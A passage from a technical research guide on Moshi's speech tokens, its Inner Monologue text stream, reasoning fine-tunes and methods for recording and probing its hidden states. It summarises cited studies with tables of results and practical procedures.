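PNMI = I(token; phone) / H(phone)

H is the entropy of the phone labels, and I is the mutual information between token and phone. A score of 0 means the token gives no information about the phone, and 1 means it determines the phone completely. The recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of American English read aloud, and covered two sentences, one read by 58 speakers and the other by 55. Codebook 1 scored 0.84 on both sentences. The acoustic codebooks scored between 0.56 and 0.67.

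The acoustic scores are probably too high. The two sentences supply only 2,436 and 1,925 frames, and a token that occurs only once counts as a perfect predictor of its phone. When Saloev and colleagues shuffled the tokens of codebook 1, it still scored 0.22 and 0.29. They report no shuffled scores for the acoustic codebooks. Acoustic tokens vary more between speakers, so more of them probably occur only once, which would raise the chance level.

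Their intervention is more convincing. They replaced every token of codebook 1 with the same constant, decoded the result and gave it to a speech recogniser. The word error rate was 19% for the original recordings, 49% for untouched Mimi audio and 70% after the replacement. The recogniser still got at least 30% of the words right. Since a constant contains no information about the words, that information must have come from codebooks 2 to 8. The sample was eight sentences from one speaker, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

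Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, overwrote codebook 1 with arbitrary numbers and judged by ear that the sound remained very similar. This doesn't really contradict the error rates, because voice and rhythm can survive while individual consonants become ambiguous, and a listener who already knows the sentence will hardly notice the difference.

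Evidence from speech production supports the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues used MRI films of people speaking to measure the width of the airway from lips to larynx, and correlated these widths with Mimi's vectors. The acoustic codebooks alone accumulated a substantial share of this phonetic information. Shi and colleagues ran Mimi at 4.4 kilobits a second, or 32 codebooks, so their totals include detail that Moshi never receives. Their results for the first eight layers should still apply to Moshi, since Ballier and colleagues found the first eight codebooks identical in both settings.

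The semantic token also seems insufficient by itself. *LM-SPT* (2025), which introduces a competing tokenizer, rebuilt speech from semantic tokens alone. Mimi's output sounded least like the original speaker, as intended, but it also preserved the words much less accurately than the other tokenizers' output did.

The acoustic codebooks also carry linguistic information, so swapping only the user's semantic tokens leaves some information about the original words in place. For the same reason, a probe that succeeds on acoustic tokens may be detecting linguistic content rather than anything about the voice.

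### A token is not a phone

An 80-millisecond frame is about as long as an average phone, but frame and phone boundaries rarely coincide. Saloev and colleagues measured mean phone lengths of 82 and 74 milliseconds in their two sentences, with standard deviations above 45 milliseconds. They argue that ABX is poorly suited to Mimi because a token always mixes in neighbouring sounds. This objection is weaker for Kyutai's version of the test, where the vowels in "beg" and "bag" have the same neighbours, but it matters for anyone who labels frames with phones.

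Within one sentence, a codebook 1 token went with its most common phone about 89% of the time. Each phone, however, was spread over the equivalent of about six equally common tokens, and those tokens changed with context. For 14 of the 15 phones that occur in both sentences, the tokens differed between the sentences more than chance would explain. A classifier trained on one set of sentences may therefore fail on another, even though the token encodes the phone well in both.

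### Voice, accent, pitch and emotion

Ballier and colleagues searched TIMIT for tokens that only men or only women produced. The share of such tokens was highest in codebook 2, at 30.9%, compared with 9.1% in codebook 1. Rare tokens can be exclusive to one sex by chance, but this should happen less often in codebook 2, where only 858 of the 2,048 entries were used and each token therefore occurred more often on average.

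The pitch and duration data come from 1,029 versions of one recording of "He arrived on time", made with software that altered the last syllable. The next table lists the number of distinct tokens in these versions alongside the gender figures and the phone scores from Saloev and colleagues. Both papers count codebooks from 0, so their codebook 0 is codebook 1 in the table.

| Codebook | Phone score (PNMI), two sentences | Tokens exclusive to one gender | Distinct tokens in 1,029 versions |
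|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (semantic) | 0.84, 0.84 | 9.1% | 27 |
| 2 | 0.62, 0.56 | 30.9% | 163 |
| 3 | 0.64, 0.66 | 22.1% | 409 |
| 4 | 0.63, 0.66 | 9.5% | 461 |
| 5 | 0.62, 0.66 | 7.4% | 577 |
| 6 | 0.63, 0.65 | 6.7% | 649 |
| 7 | 0.64, 0.67 | 7.5% | 749 |
| 8 | 0.63, 0.67 | 5.7% | 823 |

Codebook 1 barely reacted to changes in pitch between 100 and 490 hertz. A nearest-neighbour classifier using all eight codebooks identified the exact duration in 92.3% of cases, the exact pitch in 15.5% and the exact pitch glide in 8.1%. The duration result may be trivial, as Ballier and colleagues acknowledge, because a longer syllable fills more frames. The pitch score understates how well the classifier did, because the pitches were 10 hertz apart, which makes about 40 classes, and a guess of 210 for 200 counted as wrong. The classifier also checked only whether tokens were identical, so it couldn't take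 into account how close two entries were. Sadok and colleagues trained a transformer on SpeechTokenizer's tokens and estimated pitch quite accurately, although the same tokens showed almost no visible order by pitch when plotted.

The evidence on speaker identity is also clearer for SpeechTokenizer. In plots by Sadok and colleagues, speakers were barely distinguishable in its first codebook but formed distinct clusters in the fourth. *DSA-Tokenizer* (2026) likewise reports much lower speaker-classification accuracy for the first codebook than for the rest. However, SpeechTokenizer lacks Mimi's split quantizer, so speaker identity may not appear in the same codebooks in Mimi.

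Accent is easy to recover from Mimi when all codebooks are available. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) averaged the codec's vectors over each recording and trained a logistic regression to separate American from British speakers, with different speakers in training and testing. Mimi's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 88.8%, compared with about 80% for the purely acoustic codecs EnCodec and DAC. Accent is largely how people pronounce phones, so codecs with phonetic training have an advantage.

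There is less evidence on emotion. *Emotion-Aware Quantization for Discrete Speech Representations* (2026) found that heavy residual quantization of self-supervised features damages emotional information disproportionately, but it doesn't cover Mimi's codebooks. *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered few traits or few codecs. Anyone who wants to probe Moshi for a user's mood should first measure how much emotional information the tokens preserve.

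### A baseline from tokens alone

MIBURI drives gestures directly from Moshi's tokens. The *DASB* benchmark (2024) evaluates discrete tokens from several codecs, including Mimi, on common speech tasks. A probing study needs this kind of evaluation as its baseline.

The reason is mathematical. With the weights fixed, a backbone hidden state h at step s is a function of the tokens in earlier columns. For any property Y, the data-processing inequality of information theory then gives

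I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; V(0), …, V(s−1))

No layer can contain more information about the user's speech than the tokens do, but a layer can make that information easier to extract. A fair comparison therefore uses probes of the same size on the tokens and the hidden state.

The natural starting point is the summed input x_s. A linear probe on this sum of embeddings just adds up one score per token. A lookup table that learns these scores freely can fit the training data at least as well, but for the user's eight codebooks it needs 16,384 scores per class and overfits sooner. Neither can use combinations of tokens, so it is worth running a small network with one hidden layer as well. The full procedure is:

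1. Label the frames and align them with the steps, allowing for the acoustic delay. For a hidden state at step s, the baseline may use columns up to s − 1 and nothing later.
2. Train the probes on the latest column alone, then on the last 5, 25 and 125 columns, which cover 0.4, 2 and 10 seconds. The backbone can attend to earlier columns, so a baseline without history is too easy to beat.
3. Repeat this with codebook 1 alone, with codebooks 2 to 8, and with all eight.
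4. Keep the speakers and the sentences in the test set out of the training set.
5. Shuffle the labels and retrain, separately for each set of codebooks, to find the chance level.
6. Train the same probes on the hidden states, test them on the same frames, and report the difference in accuracy, with an uncertainty range from resampling the speakers.

If the property concerns Moshi's own speech, the baseline also needs Moshi's audio tokens and the text tokens, which contain the words outright.

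Suppose a probe on layer 20 identifies the city a user has just named in 80% of cases. If a probe on the latest column of tokens reaches 5% and one on the last 25 columns reaches 78%, the layer has mostly preserved information that was already easy to read from the recent tokens. If the baselines that use more columns also stay near 5%, the backbone has probably combined the sounds into a word. A probe on codebook 2 tokens alone may identify the speaker's gender almost perfectly, in which case even a perfect probe on the backbone would reveal very little about what the backbone computes.

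## What the text stream carries

A researcher can read the text token in row 1 without a classifier. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or padding, and over successive frames row 1 spells out what Moshi is saying. Kyutai calls this arrangement Inner Monologue. The text logits also show which other words were likely at each point. The text stream is the easiest place to find the content of Moshi's own speech, but its reliability depends on how Kyutai built the training text and how closely the audio follows it.

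### How Kyutai builds the text stream

Kyutai produced the text automatically. Whisper transcribed the recordings and estimated when each word begins. For the telephone calls, where each channel has long silences, Défossez and colleagues added a software package, whisper-timestamped, to get more reliable word times. They then filled the text stream in four steps:

1. Put PAD in every frame.
2. Multiply each word's start time by 12.5 to find t, the frame in which it begins.
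3. Write the word's tokens into frames t, t + 1 and so on, one token per frame.
4. Write EPAD into frame t − 1, unless that frame already contains a token of the previous word.

If a word begins in the very first frame, EPAD takes that frame and the word moves back by one.

Suppose Moshi says "I am Moshi", with the words starting at 3.46, 3.55 and 3.95 seconds, in frames 44, 45 and 50. The times and the split of "Moshi" into pieces are made up.

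| Frame | Starts at (seconds) | Text token | Sound in the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.36 | EPAD | Near-silence |
| 44 | 3.44 | "I" | "I" |
| 45 | 3.52 | "am" | End of "I", start of "am" |
| 46 | 3.60 | PAD | "am" |
| 47 | 3.68 | PAD | "am" |
| 48 | 3.76 | PAD | End of "am" |
| 49 | 3.84 | EPAD | Short pause |
| 50 | 3.92 | "M" | Start of the "m" |
| 51 | 4.00 | "osh" | "m", then "o" |
| 52 | 4.08 | "i" | "o" |
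| 53 | 4.16 | PAD | "sh" |
| 54 | 4.24 | PAD | Final "i" |

"Am" has no EPAD before it because the EPAD would have overwritten "I". The text of "Moshi" is complete in frame 52, two frames before its last vowel. If a word has many text tokens and is spoken quickly, its audio would finish before its text. Anyone who labels hidden states with "the current word" therefore has to choose between the word in the text stream and the word being spoken.

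(Equation 5 of the technical report writes a word's tokens to frames t + j without giving the first value of j. The accompanying description places EPAD directly before the word, which fits a count from 0, as in the table.)

In English conversation, about 65% of the tokens are padding. Kyutai halved the weight of padding tokens in the pre-training loss so that they would not dominate it. EPAD wasn't strictly necessary, but Défossez and colleagues found that it helped to separate the decision to start a word from the choice of which word. This also lets researchers examine the two decisions separately. In the example, the logits of step 49 show how likely Moshi was to begin a word next, and those of step 50 show which words were likely candidates.

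The word timestamps contain errors. In *TurnGuide*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a different speech model on the same telephone calls with the same timestamp package. They allowed a tolerance of 0.6 seconds because the package sometimes timestamped the first word after a pause as part of the speech before the pause. Moshi's training text probably has similar errors, so a text token can be several frames away from its sound.

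### What Moshi loses without the text

Kyutai also compared models with and without the text stream in its test, where each model continues three-second recordings. The text stream lowered the negative log-likelihood of the transcripts from 3.65 to 2.77, a larger drop than all the other changes in the series combined (from 4.36 to 3.65). The transcripts also grew from 602 to 1,920 characters, which matters because weak speech models tend to fall silent. Some of the improvement in likelihood may come from this extra length, since a text model usually predicts words better with more context.

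The effect was even clearer on factual questions. Défossez and colleagues played spoken questions to Moshi and compared its accuracy with Helium's on the written versions.

| Question set | Moshi without the text stream | Moshi with the text stream | Helium, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Questions | 9.2% | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| LlaMA Questions | 21.0% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| TriviaQA | 7.3% | 22.8% | 56.4% |

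Adding the text stream roughly tripled accuracy on all three question sets and required one more token per frame. Moshi reached more than 80% of Helium's score on the first two sets but only 40% on TriviaQA. Lost knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for the TriviaQA gap, because Moshi scored 49.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam given as text, after all its audio training, compared with 54.3% for Helium. Défossez and colleagues found that Moshi had particular trouble with questions several sentences long and with unusual syntax, such as "On the human body, a keloid is a type of what?" Both were rare in its conversational training data.

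Removing the text stream before training changes every weight in the network, so the ablation can't establish whether the text token determines the content of Moshi's speech. The version without text may never have learned to connect Helium's facts with speech, or it may contain the facts and fail to turn them into semantic tokens. If the text tokens do determine the content, they could do so by two routes. Each token enters the Depth Transformer in the same frame and returns to the backbone in the next frame as a word embedding, the kind of input that Helium learned from. Blocking one route at a time in the trained model would show which matters.

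Some of Kyutai's other results suggest that the benefit depends on the model writing the text while it answers. In the word and story tests, only the audio tokens count towards the score. Two of the models started from Helium, and one was then trained on audio alone and the other on audio and text.

| Task (chance is 50%) | Trained on audio alone | Trained on audio and text |
|---|---|---|
| Real word or invented word | 74.3% | 72.6% |
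| Fitting story ending or unrelated one | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| Fitting story ending or subtly incoherent one | 58.7% | 60.8% |

The differences are about two points at most and go in both directions. So training with text seems to have barely changed the model's grasp of spoken language, while its spoken answers became three times as accurate. The comparison is indirect, because judging a recording and answering a question are different tasks.

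Word-by-word text doesn't help every model. Cui and colleagues trained GLM-4-Voice, which has 9 billion parameters, on 2,000 hours of telephone calls in several formats, and had GPT-4o rate the resulting dialogues from 0 to 10. Speech alone, in chunks of 400 milliseconds, scored 5.91. Adding text in Moshi's format lowered the score to 5.58. Inserting the text from the start of each speaking turn, well ahead of the sound, raised it to 7.27. They argue that Moshi's format breaks the meaning into fragments that are too small. But their model made only two passes through those calls, a tiny fraction of Moshi's audio training. I take their result as evidence that the format needs long training, not that Kyutai's ablation was wrong.

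### How the delay determines which stream sets the words

Each token depends on the tokens before it, so the stream that runs ahead determines the words. Défossez and colleagues used this to train the same architecture as a speech recogniser, with the text two seconds (25 frames) behind the audio, and as a speech synthesiser, with the audio two seconds behind the text.

To use the model as a speech recogniser, the software feeds in the audio tokens of a real recording, ignores the model's audio predictions and keeps only the text. By the time the model writes a word, it has received that word and the next two seconds of sound. Its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken, was 5.7% on LibriSpeech. A dedicated streaming recogniser with a similar delay reached 3.6%.

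The synthesiser needs a script with padding in the right places, which ordinary text doesn't have, so the software lets the model set the timing by choosing PAD and EPAD freely. When the model chooses any other token, the software replaces it with the next word of the script. If the recent share of padding falls below a target, a small bonus on the padding logits slows the speech down. A separate recogniser transcribed the output with a word error rate of 4.7%, compared with 5.9% for the synthesis model Vall-E and 1.81% for NaturalSpeech 3, both of which need the full text in advance.

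Conversational Moshi has no delay between text and audio, so a word's text token and the semantic token of its first sound belong to the same step. Row 1 is the earliest readable sign of the next word only because the software samples the text token first, and it leads by a fraction of a frame. Both tokens also depend on the same context vector, which may already strongly favour one word before the text head runs.

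The order is less strict in the training data, where a word's sound begins before its text when the timestamp is late. This may help explain a result from the Hindi model Human-1, which Singh and colleagues report predicted about 70% of the text tokens other than PAD correctly during training. That seems high for casual conversation. Later pieces of a word are easy to guess from the first, and the count may include EPAD tokens. But the model also received the real audio of all earlier frames, so it could sometimes have recognised a word whose sound had already begun. To the extent that this happens in Moshi, the text stream transcribes speech that has already started instead of determining it.

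The text stream controls when Moshi speaks. Défossez and colleagues report that forcing EPAD into row 1 makes Moshi start talking immediately, and Shih, Raj and colleagues (*Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, 2025) report that forcing PAD keeps it silent. A researcher can start or stop speech by changing this single row, and can use the probability of EPAD to measure how close Moshi is to speaking.

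### Whether the audio can depart from the text

The architecture does not force the audio to match the text. The Depth Transformer receives both the text token and the context vector, and these can conflict. For example, the context vector might make "Paris" 95% likely and "Rome" 3% likely, but the random draw might pick "Rome". The Depth Transformer then receives the token for "Rome" and a context vector that strongly favors "Paris". The network was trained to make audio that fits the text, but its training rarely included such conflicts. It was also trained to produce speech without text, because Kyutai masked text tokens with a probability of 30% during the first audio stage.

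Moshi sometimes produces sound when its text stream contains no words. Défossez and colleagues looked for this mismatch while testing compressed versions of the model. They computed the entropy of each stream, which is zero when the same token repeats and rises as the tokens become more varied. When Moshi is silent, the text entropy is zero because every token is PAD, and the audio entropy is low because the audio uses only a small set of "silence tokens". A text entropy of zero with a median audio entropy above 2 indicates background noise. With weights compressed to three bits, this occurred in 5.9% of the windows under the finer of two compression settings. It was rare without compression, where 95.8% of the windows had none of the four faults the researchers looked for. This method can't detect cases where Moshi says one word and writes another.

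The evidence on whether Moshi speaks the same words as its text stream is indirect but mostly favourable. The synthesiser's 4.7% error rate includes mistakes by the recogniser that checked it, so its speech followed the written script closely. However, the synthesiser had two seconds to prepare each word, and Moshi has none. Further evidence comes from preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Shih and colleagues computed the probabilities of these answers from the text stream alone. After tuning, the spoken answers, judged from the audio, arrived sooner and were at least as accurate, as expected if the speech follows the text.

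Shih and colleagues transcribed Moshi's audio and measured 42.8% accuracy on LlaMA Questions, where Kyutai had reported 62.3%. Differences in prompting, sampling and scoring seem to me the more likely causes of the gap, though disagreement between Moshi's text and audio could also contribute.

The released weights allow a direct test. A researcher can save row 1 during a conversation, decode the audio, transcribe it with a recogniser and compute the word error rate between the two texts. Three precautions would make the result more useful:

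- The recogniser should not be Whisper. Moshi learned its text from Whisper's transcripts, so the two may share mistakes, and Whisper often leaves out hesitations such as "um".
- People should listen to a sample of the mismatches, to find out how many are errors by the recogniser.
- The mismatches should be sorted by the probability of the text token. If the audio sometimes follows the context vector against the text, mismatches should be most common for words that Moshi drew with a low probability.

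Compressing Moshi's weights to four bits can make the content of its answers worse while its audio still sounds fine. Depending on the setting, the MMLU score fell from 49.7% to 39.8% or 42.2%, but the share of audio windows without faults hardly changed, at 94.0% or 95.7%. This matters to anyone who compresses the model to run experiments on a small graphics card.

### What the stream leaves out

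Row 1 contains text for Moshi's speech only. Défossez and colleagues left out text for the user's speech because transcribing it in real time would be difficult, and relying on an external recogniser would defeat the purpose of a speech-to-speech model. If Moshi mishears "Austria" as "Australia", the mistake appears in the text only when it affects the reply, so finding it earlier requires examining the hidden states.

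The text stream also leaves out tone. A text token can carry at most 15 bits, and English speech needs three or four tokens a second, so the text carries at most about 60 bits a second, compared with 1,100 for the audio. Kyutai gave Moshi its voice with recordings of an actor in more than 70 speaking styles, and trained it to speak angrily or like a pirate on request. A sentence produces the same text tokens whether Moshi says it kindly or with contempt. This affects safety testing because Kyutai measured toxicity only on Moshi's text, which scored 83 out of 100 for safety on the ALERT benchmark. Défossez and colleagues acknowledge that irony and tone can change the meaning.

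Despite its name, the Inner Monologue stream contains speech rather than a record of reasoning. In the training data, the words in row 1 are spoken aloud, so Moshi has no examples of private working to learn from. Shih and colleagues noticed that in several cases where the original model solved a maths problem correctly, it had first reasoned through it. Any other computation that leads to an answer happens in the hidden states, and the text stream contains only its result.

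### Reasoning written into the stream

Shih and colleagues later fine-tuned Moshi to reason in row 1, where it writes a transcript of the user's question, a chain of reasoning steps, and the words of the reply. Special tokens mark where the reasoning starts and ends, and Moshi's audio stays silent while it reasons. The transcript runs six frames, or 480 milliseconds, behind the user's voice. For the training questions, Shih and colleagues reduced a text collection to about 690,000 short examples, rewrote them in a conversational style, and converted them to speech.

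| Task | Original Moshi | With reasoning, no user transcript | With reasoning and user transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy (science questions) | 30.2% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| ARC, challenge | 21.5% | 44.0% | 59.8% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 22.8% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 23.8% | 46.3% | 56.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 8.7% | 12.2% | 16.1% |
| LlaMA Questions (facts) | 42.8% | 59.9% | 57.8% |

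The transcript helped with every reasoning task but not with simple facts. Writing down the question may help because it gives the backbone the words as text, the form Helium learned from, just as Inner Monologue does for Moshi's own speech. The transcript also adds the user's words to the text stream, which otherwise lacks them. But this happens only in a model whose weights have changed, and the original Moshi may not represent the user's words in the same way.

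A smaller experiment on GSM8K separates the effect of reasoning from that of additional training. Shih and colleagues trained one model to reason in text (17.5%), one to reason aloud (17.2%) and one to answer directly (3.5%). The original Moshi scored 8.7%, so more training on questions and answers alone made it worse, and the improvement came from the intermediate steps. Spoken reasoning worked about as well as text but made the whole response three times as long.

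Silent reasoning delays the answer, so Shih and colleagues also trained Moshi to begin before the user finishes. They needed to know how much of a question is enough to start on. Let X(p) be the probability that an outside language model gives to the correct reasoning and answer after the first p of N words. Their measure of completeness is

ζ(p) = 1 − D(X(N) ‖ X(p)) / D(X(N) ‖ X(0))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 before the question starts and 1 at its end. In the training examples, reasoning began once ζ passed a threshold such as 0.75. Preference tuning then shortened the wait by about 30 tokens on average, or 2.4 seconds, with no loss of accuracy. In this version, reasoning and transcript alternate in row 1, with further special tokens at each switch. A researcher has to keep track of these markers to know whether a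 word belongs to the user, to the reasoning or to the reply.

*RetroThinker* (2026) trained Moshi to check its own reasoning steps. After each step, the model writes a token that marks the step as right or wrong, and if it was wrong, the model writes a corrected one. Nothing is erased, so the mistakes remain readable. In one example, a user said that a rug was 5 feet wider than a chair and gave the chair's width, 3 feet, only at the end. Moshi had already written "The rug is 5 feet wide". It marked this as wrong and wrote that the rug was 3 + 5 = 8 feet wide. On spoken GSM8K problems, the best version was 11 percentage points more accurate than ordinary reasoning at about the same delay. On three-step problems, accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 23.1% for a version that reasoned early but didn't revise. Both were close to zero on problems with six or more steps.

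The self-checks are only a rough guide to what the model gets wrong. In one version that started reasoning early, 23% of the revisions fixed a logical error and 32% took in new information from the user, but 42% repeated the rejected step without changing its logic. Replacing Moshi's verdicts with those of a larger language model raised accuracy only from 35% to 42%, so most failures came from the corrections, not the checking. The gains in both studies show that writing steps down helps Moshi reach the answer, but not that the written steps contain everything the answer depends on. One test would be to change a number in the middle of the reasoning and check whether the spoken answer changes with it.

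### Replacing the alphabet

To build Human-1, Singh and colleagues replaced all of Moshi's text tokens, because its tokenizer doesn't cover Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The new vocabulary also has 32,000 entries, but token 500, for example, now stands for something else. They restarted the text head and both transformers' text embeddings from random values, and the total loss fell from about 20 to 3.5 within 4,000 steps, less than half of one pass through the Hindi data. This suggests that text is not deeply entangled with the rest of the network, since replacing all of its tokens should otherwise have done lasting damage to the speech.

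Native speakers rated the naturalness of the resulting voice at 4.10 out of 5, compared with 4.55 for human recordings. The network can thus learn a new set of written symbols quickly and keep its ability to speak. It also learned text and audio at different rates during fine-tuning. After about 4,800 steps, the text loss on held-out conversations began to rise, a sign of overfitting, while the audio loss was still falling slightly.

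This doesn't show that text can be detached without changing the two transformers' blocks, because Singh and colleagues continued to train those blocks. In the first stage, they used a learning rate ten times the one Kyutai used when it introduced the second audio stream, so the blocks had ample opportunity to adapt to the new tokens. Freezing the blocks and training only the new embeddings and text head would be a cleaner test.

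The content of Human-1's speech is much weaker than its sound. Raters found that 53% of its replies followed the context appropriately and 42% were complete. After an interruption, its replies averaged 0.564 out of 5 for relevance and quality, while the commercial assistants scored above 4.8. The training data may explain this, since casual conversations between two people contain few examples of an assistant answering questions. Much of Helium's knowledge may also be accessible only through English tokens. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask Human-1 in Hindi the factual questions that Moshi answers correctly in English, before and after briefly training it on Hindi question answering.

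## Recording and probing the Temporal Transformer

Because the text stream contains only Moshi's own words, studying how Moshi listens means recording the backbone's hidden states and training probes on them.

### Which code to run

The 16-bit weights, such as Kyutai's *moshika pytorch bf16*, are the natural starting point because compression would change the hidden states and Kyutai's PyTorch package does not support compressed weights. The package needs a graphics card with about 24 GB of memory.

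Kyutai's code runs Moshi in a live loop. It encodes each frame of the user's recording with Mimi and passes the tokens to the `step` function, which returns Moshi's own tokens. The example loop in Kyutai's instructions samples audio tokens at a temperature of 0.8 and text tokens at 0.7. Temperatures below 1 increase the chance of sampling the most likely tokens. Any recording can serve as the user's audio, and Moshi listens and speaks at the same time, as it would in a real conversation.

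To record hidden states from this loop, a researcher attaches a hook, a function that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. Kyutai's package runs some of its GPU work as CUDA graphs, which replay a stored series of operations without executing the Python code in between, so a hook inside such a graph may run only in the first few steps. The researcher can detect this by checking whether there are fewer saved states than frames.

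In Hugging Face's Transformers library, Moshi's `generate()` function assumes a silent user, as noted earlier. Its `forward()` function takes the user's audio, Moshi's audio and the text stream together, and can return the hidden states of every layer. This is teacher forcing, in which Moshi processes a fixed conversation and its predictions don't affect later inputs. Each position can attend only to earlier ones, so one pass over a finished conversation gives the same states as running it step by step, apart from rounding. The states of all layers take about 0.8 GB for a four-minute conversation.

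The default configuration of this version differs from the technical report in its feed-forward widths, as described earlier. Two details in Hugging Face's documentation can cause trouble when preparing inputs. Its sample text stream has the tokenizer's unknown token where Kyutai puts EPAD. One tip is to replace the user's audio with zeros when testing a reply, but that would delete the question. The example code correctly replaces Moshi's audio instead.

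A good procedure uses both implementations:

1. Play a recorded user into Kyutai's loop and save the user's tokens, Moshi's audio tokens and the text tokens.
2. Rebuild the 17-row grid. The tokens that `step` returns are already aligned by audio frame, so the acoustic tokens have to move back by one column.
3. Run a teacher-forced pass over the grid and save the layers of interest.
4. Compute the average log-probability that this pass gives to the saved text tokens. Then shift the audio rows by one column and run it again. If the first alignment was right, the shift should lower the average.

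The last step matters because a misaligned grid raises no error. This step also shows whether `forward()` applies the acoustic delay itself, in which case the grid would contain the delay twice.

In *DyaPlex*, Nagano, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded PersonaPlex in a similar way to build a system that generates gestures. They computed all 32 layers in a single teacher-forced pass over each conversation, using audio from both speakers and a text stream built from word timings. Because the voices were human, they placed a text prompt and about ten seconds of the speaker's voice before each conversation to match PersonaPlex's training. Moshi accepts no voice prompt, and its last training stage gave it a single voice, so human speech in its own audio rows is unfamiliar input. This is a reason to replay tokens that Moshi generated itself.

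PyTorch's own hooks are enough to record or change a layer, so probing doesn't need a special library. nnsight wraps PyTorch modules and should in principle work with either implementation. TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, supports a fixed list of architectures and is generally designed for one transformer with one token per position, so its current list is worth checking before planning to use it.

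### How much storage the states need

In 16-bit precision, one hidden state takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes. At 12.5 states a second, each layer produces about 102 kB per second of conversation.

| What to save | Per second | 1 hour | 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 tokens, two bytes each | 425 bytes | 1.5 MB | 0.12 GB |
| One backbone layer | 102 kB | 369 MB | 29 GB |
| Text logits | 800 kB | 2.9 GB | 230 GB |
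| All 32 backbone layers | 3.3 MB | 11.8 GB | 944 GB |

The tokens are the part to keep permanently, because a teacher-forced pass can recreate everything else from them. There is no reason to save text logits alongside z_s, since multiplying z_s by the text head reproduces them. Storing the activations of all 32 layers for the 3,435 hours of conversation that Nagano and colleagues had for training would take about 40 terabytes.

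Saving every fifth frame cuts the space to a fifth and loses little information about properties that change slowly, such as the topic, but it would be useless for studying speech sounds. The checkpoint uses bfloat16, which covers a far wider range than float16, whose largest value is 65,504. A few dimensions of a transformer's hidden state can be extremely large, so it is safer to save the states as bfloat16 than to convert them to float16.

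### Matching states to sounds

The latest user semantic token that can affect step s comes from frame s − 1, so a probe for what the user is saying should pair step s with that frame. If step s is paired with frame s instead, the probe has to predict the user's speech 80 milliseconds ahead. This mistake is easy to miss because neighbouring frames sound alike, so the misaligned probe may still score well.

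For a word that ends e seconds into the recording, the first step to receive the semantic token of its last frame is

s = ⌈12.5 × e⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. If a word ends at 4.30 seconds, 12.5 × 4.30 is 53.75, so the word ends in frame 54 and step 55 is the first to have all of it. The acoustic tokens of frame 54 arrive one step later.

Software that locates words in a recording is often wrong by a frame or more, so it is better to train probes at a range of offsets, for example from ten steps before the computed step to ten after, and plot accuracy against offset. Accuracy should rise steeply around the computed step. If it rises earlier, the word may have been predictable from context, the word times may be late, or the grid may contain tokens from the future.

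Array indices are another possible source of error. In a teacher-forced pass, position p takes column p as its input and produces the hidden state for step p + 1. The Transformers version returns 33 entries per position. Entry 0 is the summed input x_s, and the next 31 are the outputs of layers 1 to 31. In most models in that library, the final entry has already passed through the last normalisation, so it would be z_s rather than the raw output of layer 32. Comparing it with the vector that goes into the text head would show whether this holds for Moshi.

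Papers also number frames differently. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same index t to the user's latest frame and to the output Moshi produces in response. The technical report numbers these as the user's frame s − 1 and Moshi's step s. The user's next token in Chang and colleagues' paper is therefore A′(s, 1) in the report's notation, the semantic token that arrives just after step s.

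### Reading earlier layers with the text head

For the hidden state h of layer ℓ at step s, the logit lens computes

softmax(W · Norm(h))

where W is the text head and Norm is the backbone's final normalisation. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) includes this normalisation. The formula that Chang and colleagues print leaves it out, and without it the probabilities of different layers are hard to compare, because hidden states usually grow from layer to layer.

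When Moshi is listening, the final layer predicts PAD at almost every step. Removing PAD and EPAD and rescaling the remaining probabilities shows the most probable word at a given layer, assuming the layer produces a word at all.

Chang and colleagues applied the lens to PersonaPlex, which descends from Moshi, while it listened to synthetic speech. The model's text stream contained mostly PAD, but at the middle layers the lens gave words that fit the user's sentence. During a question about the pros and cons of renewable energy, the lens gave "own" and "pro" after "their", "and" after "pros", and then "con" and "cons". During a question about tap water, it gave "water" near "tap" and "drink" near the "to" of "safe to drink".

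A layer can hardly predict "cons" unless earlier computation has recognised "pros and" in the sound. These examples are therefore direct evidence that the backbone converts the user's speech into something like text, even though nobody trained the text stream to contain the user's words. But Chang and colleagues do not report a success rate over their 100 recordings, and all their examples come from PersonaPlex.

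A researcher could test this in Moshi with a set of transcribed user recordings. For each word, they would find the rank of that word and of the next word among the 32,000 entries at every layer. Repeating the calculation with the transcript of a different recording would give the rank expected by chance.

The lens can miss words that a layer represents in directions the text head doesn't use. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* therefore adds two other methods. The first is a linear probe for the current word and the next. The second is the latent lens, which runs the same model on written text and averages each word's hidden states at each layer. It then finds the words whose averages are closest to a hidden state produced by speech. The latent lens should suit Moshi, which still scores close to Helium on written exam questions. Hugging Face's version of Moshi also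 has a class that runs the backbone on text alone.

Chang and colleagues also tracked the backbone's predictions of audio, using two measures. "Perception affinity" is the probability that the lens gives to the user's next semantic token, and "generation affinity" is the average probability it gives to Moshi's own text token and semantic token. Across 100 conversations, perception affinity in PersonaPlex was high while the user spoke and fell soon after, while generation affinity rose as the reply began. In the last layers, generation affinity stayed high and perception affinity low even while the user was speaking. This is because those layers have to prepare the model's output, which is silence at that point.

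Training PersonaPlex to predict the user's audio seems to have left a prediction of that audio in the backbone's middle layers. However, it is uncertain how the method applies to audio. The formula uses a single output matrix for the whole vocabulary, but Moshi's backbone has such a matrix only for text. The backbone's audio embedding tables have the right width and could be used instead, but the formula doesn't specify this. A trained probe would avoid the problem.

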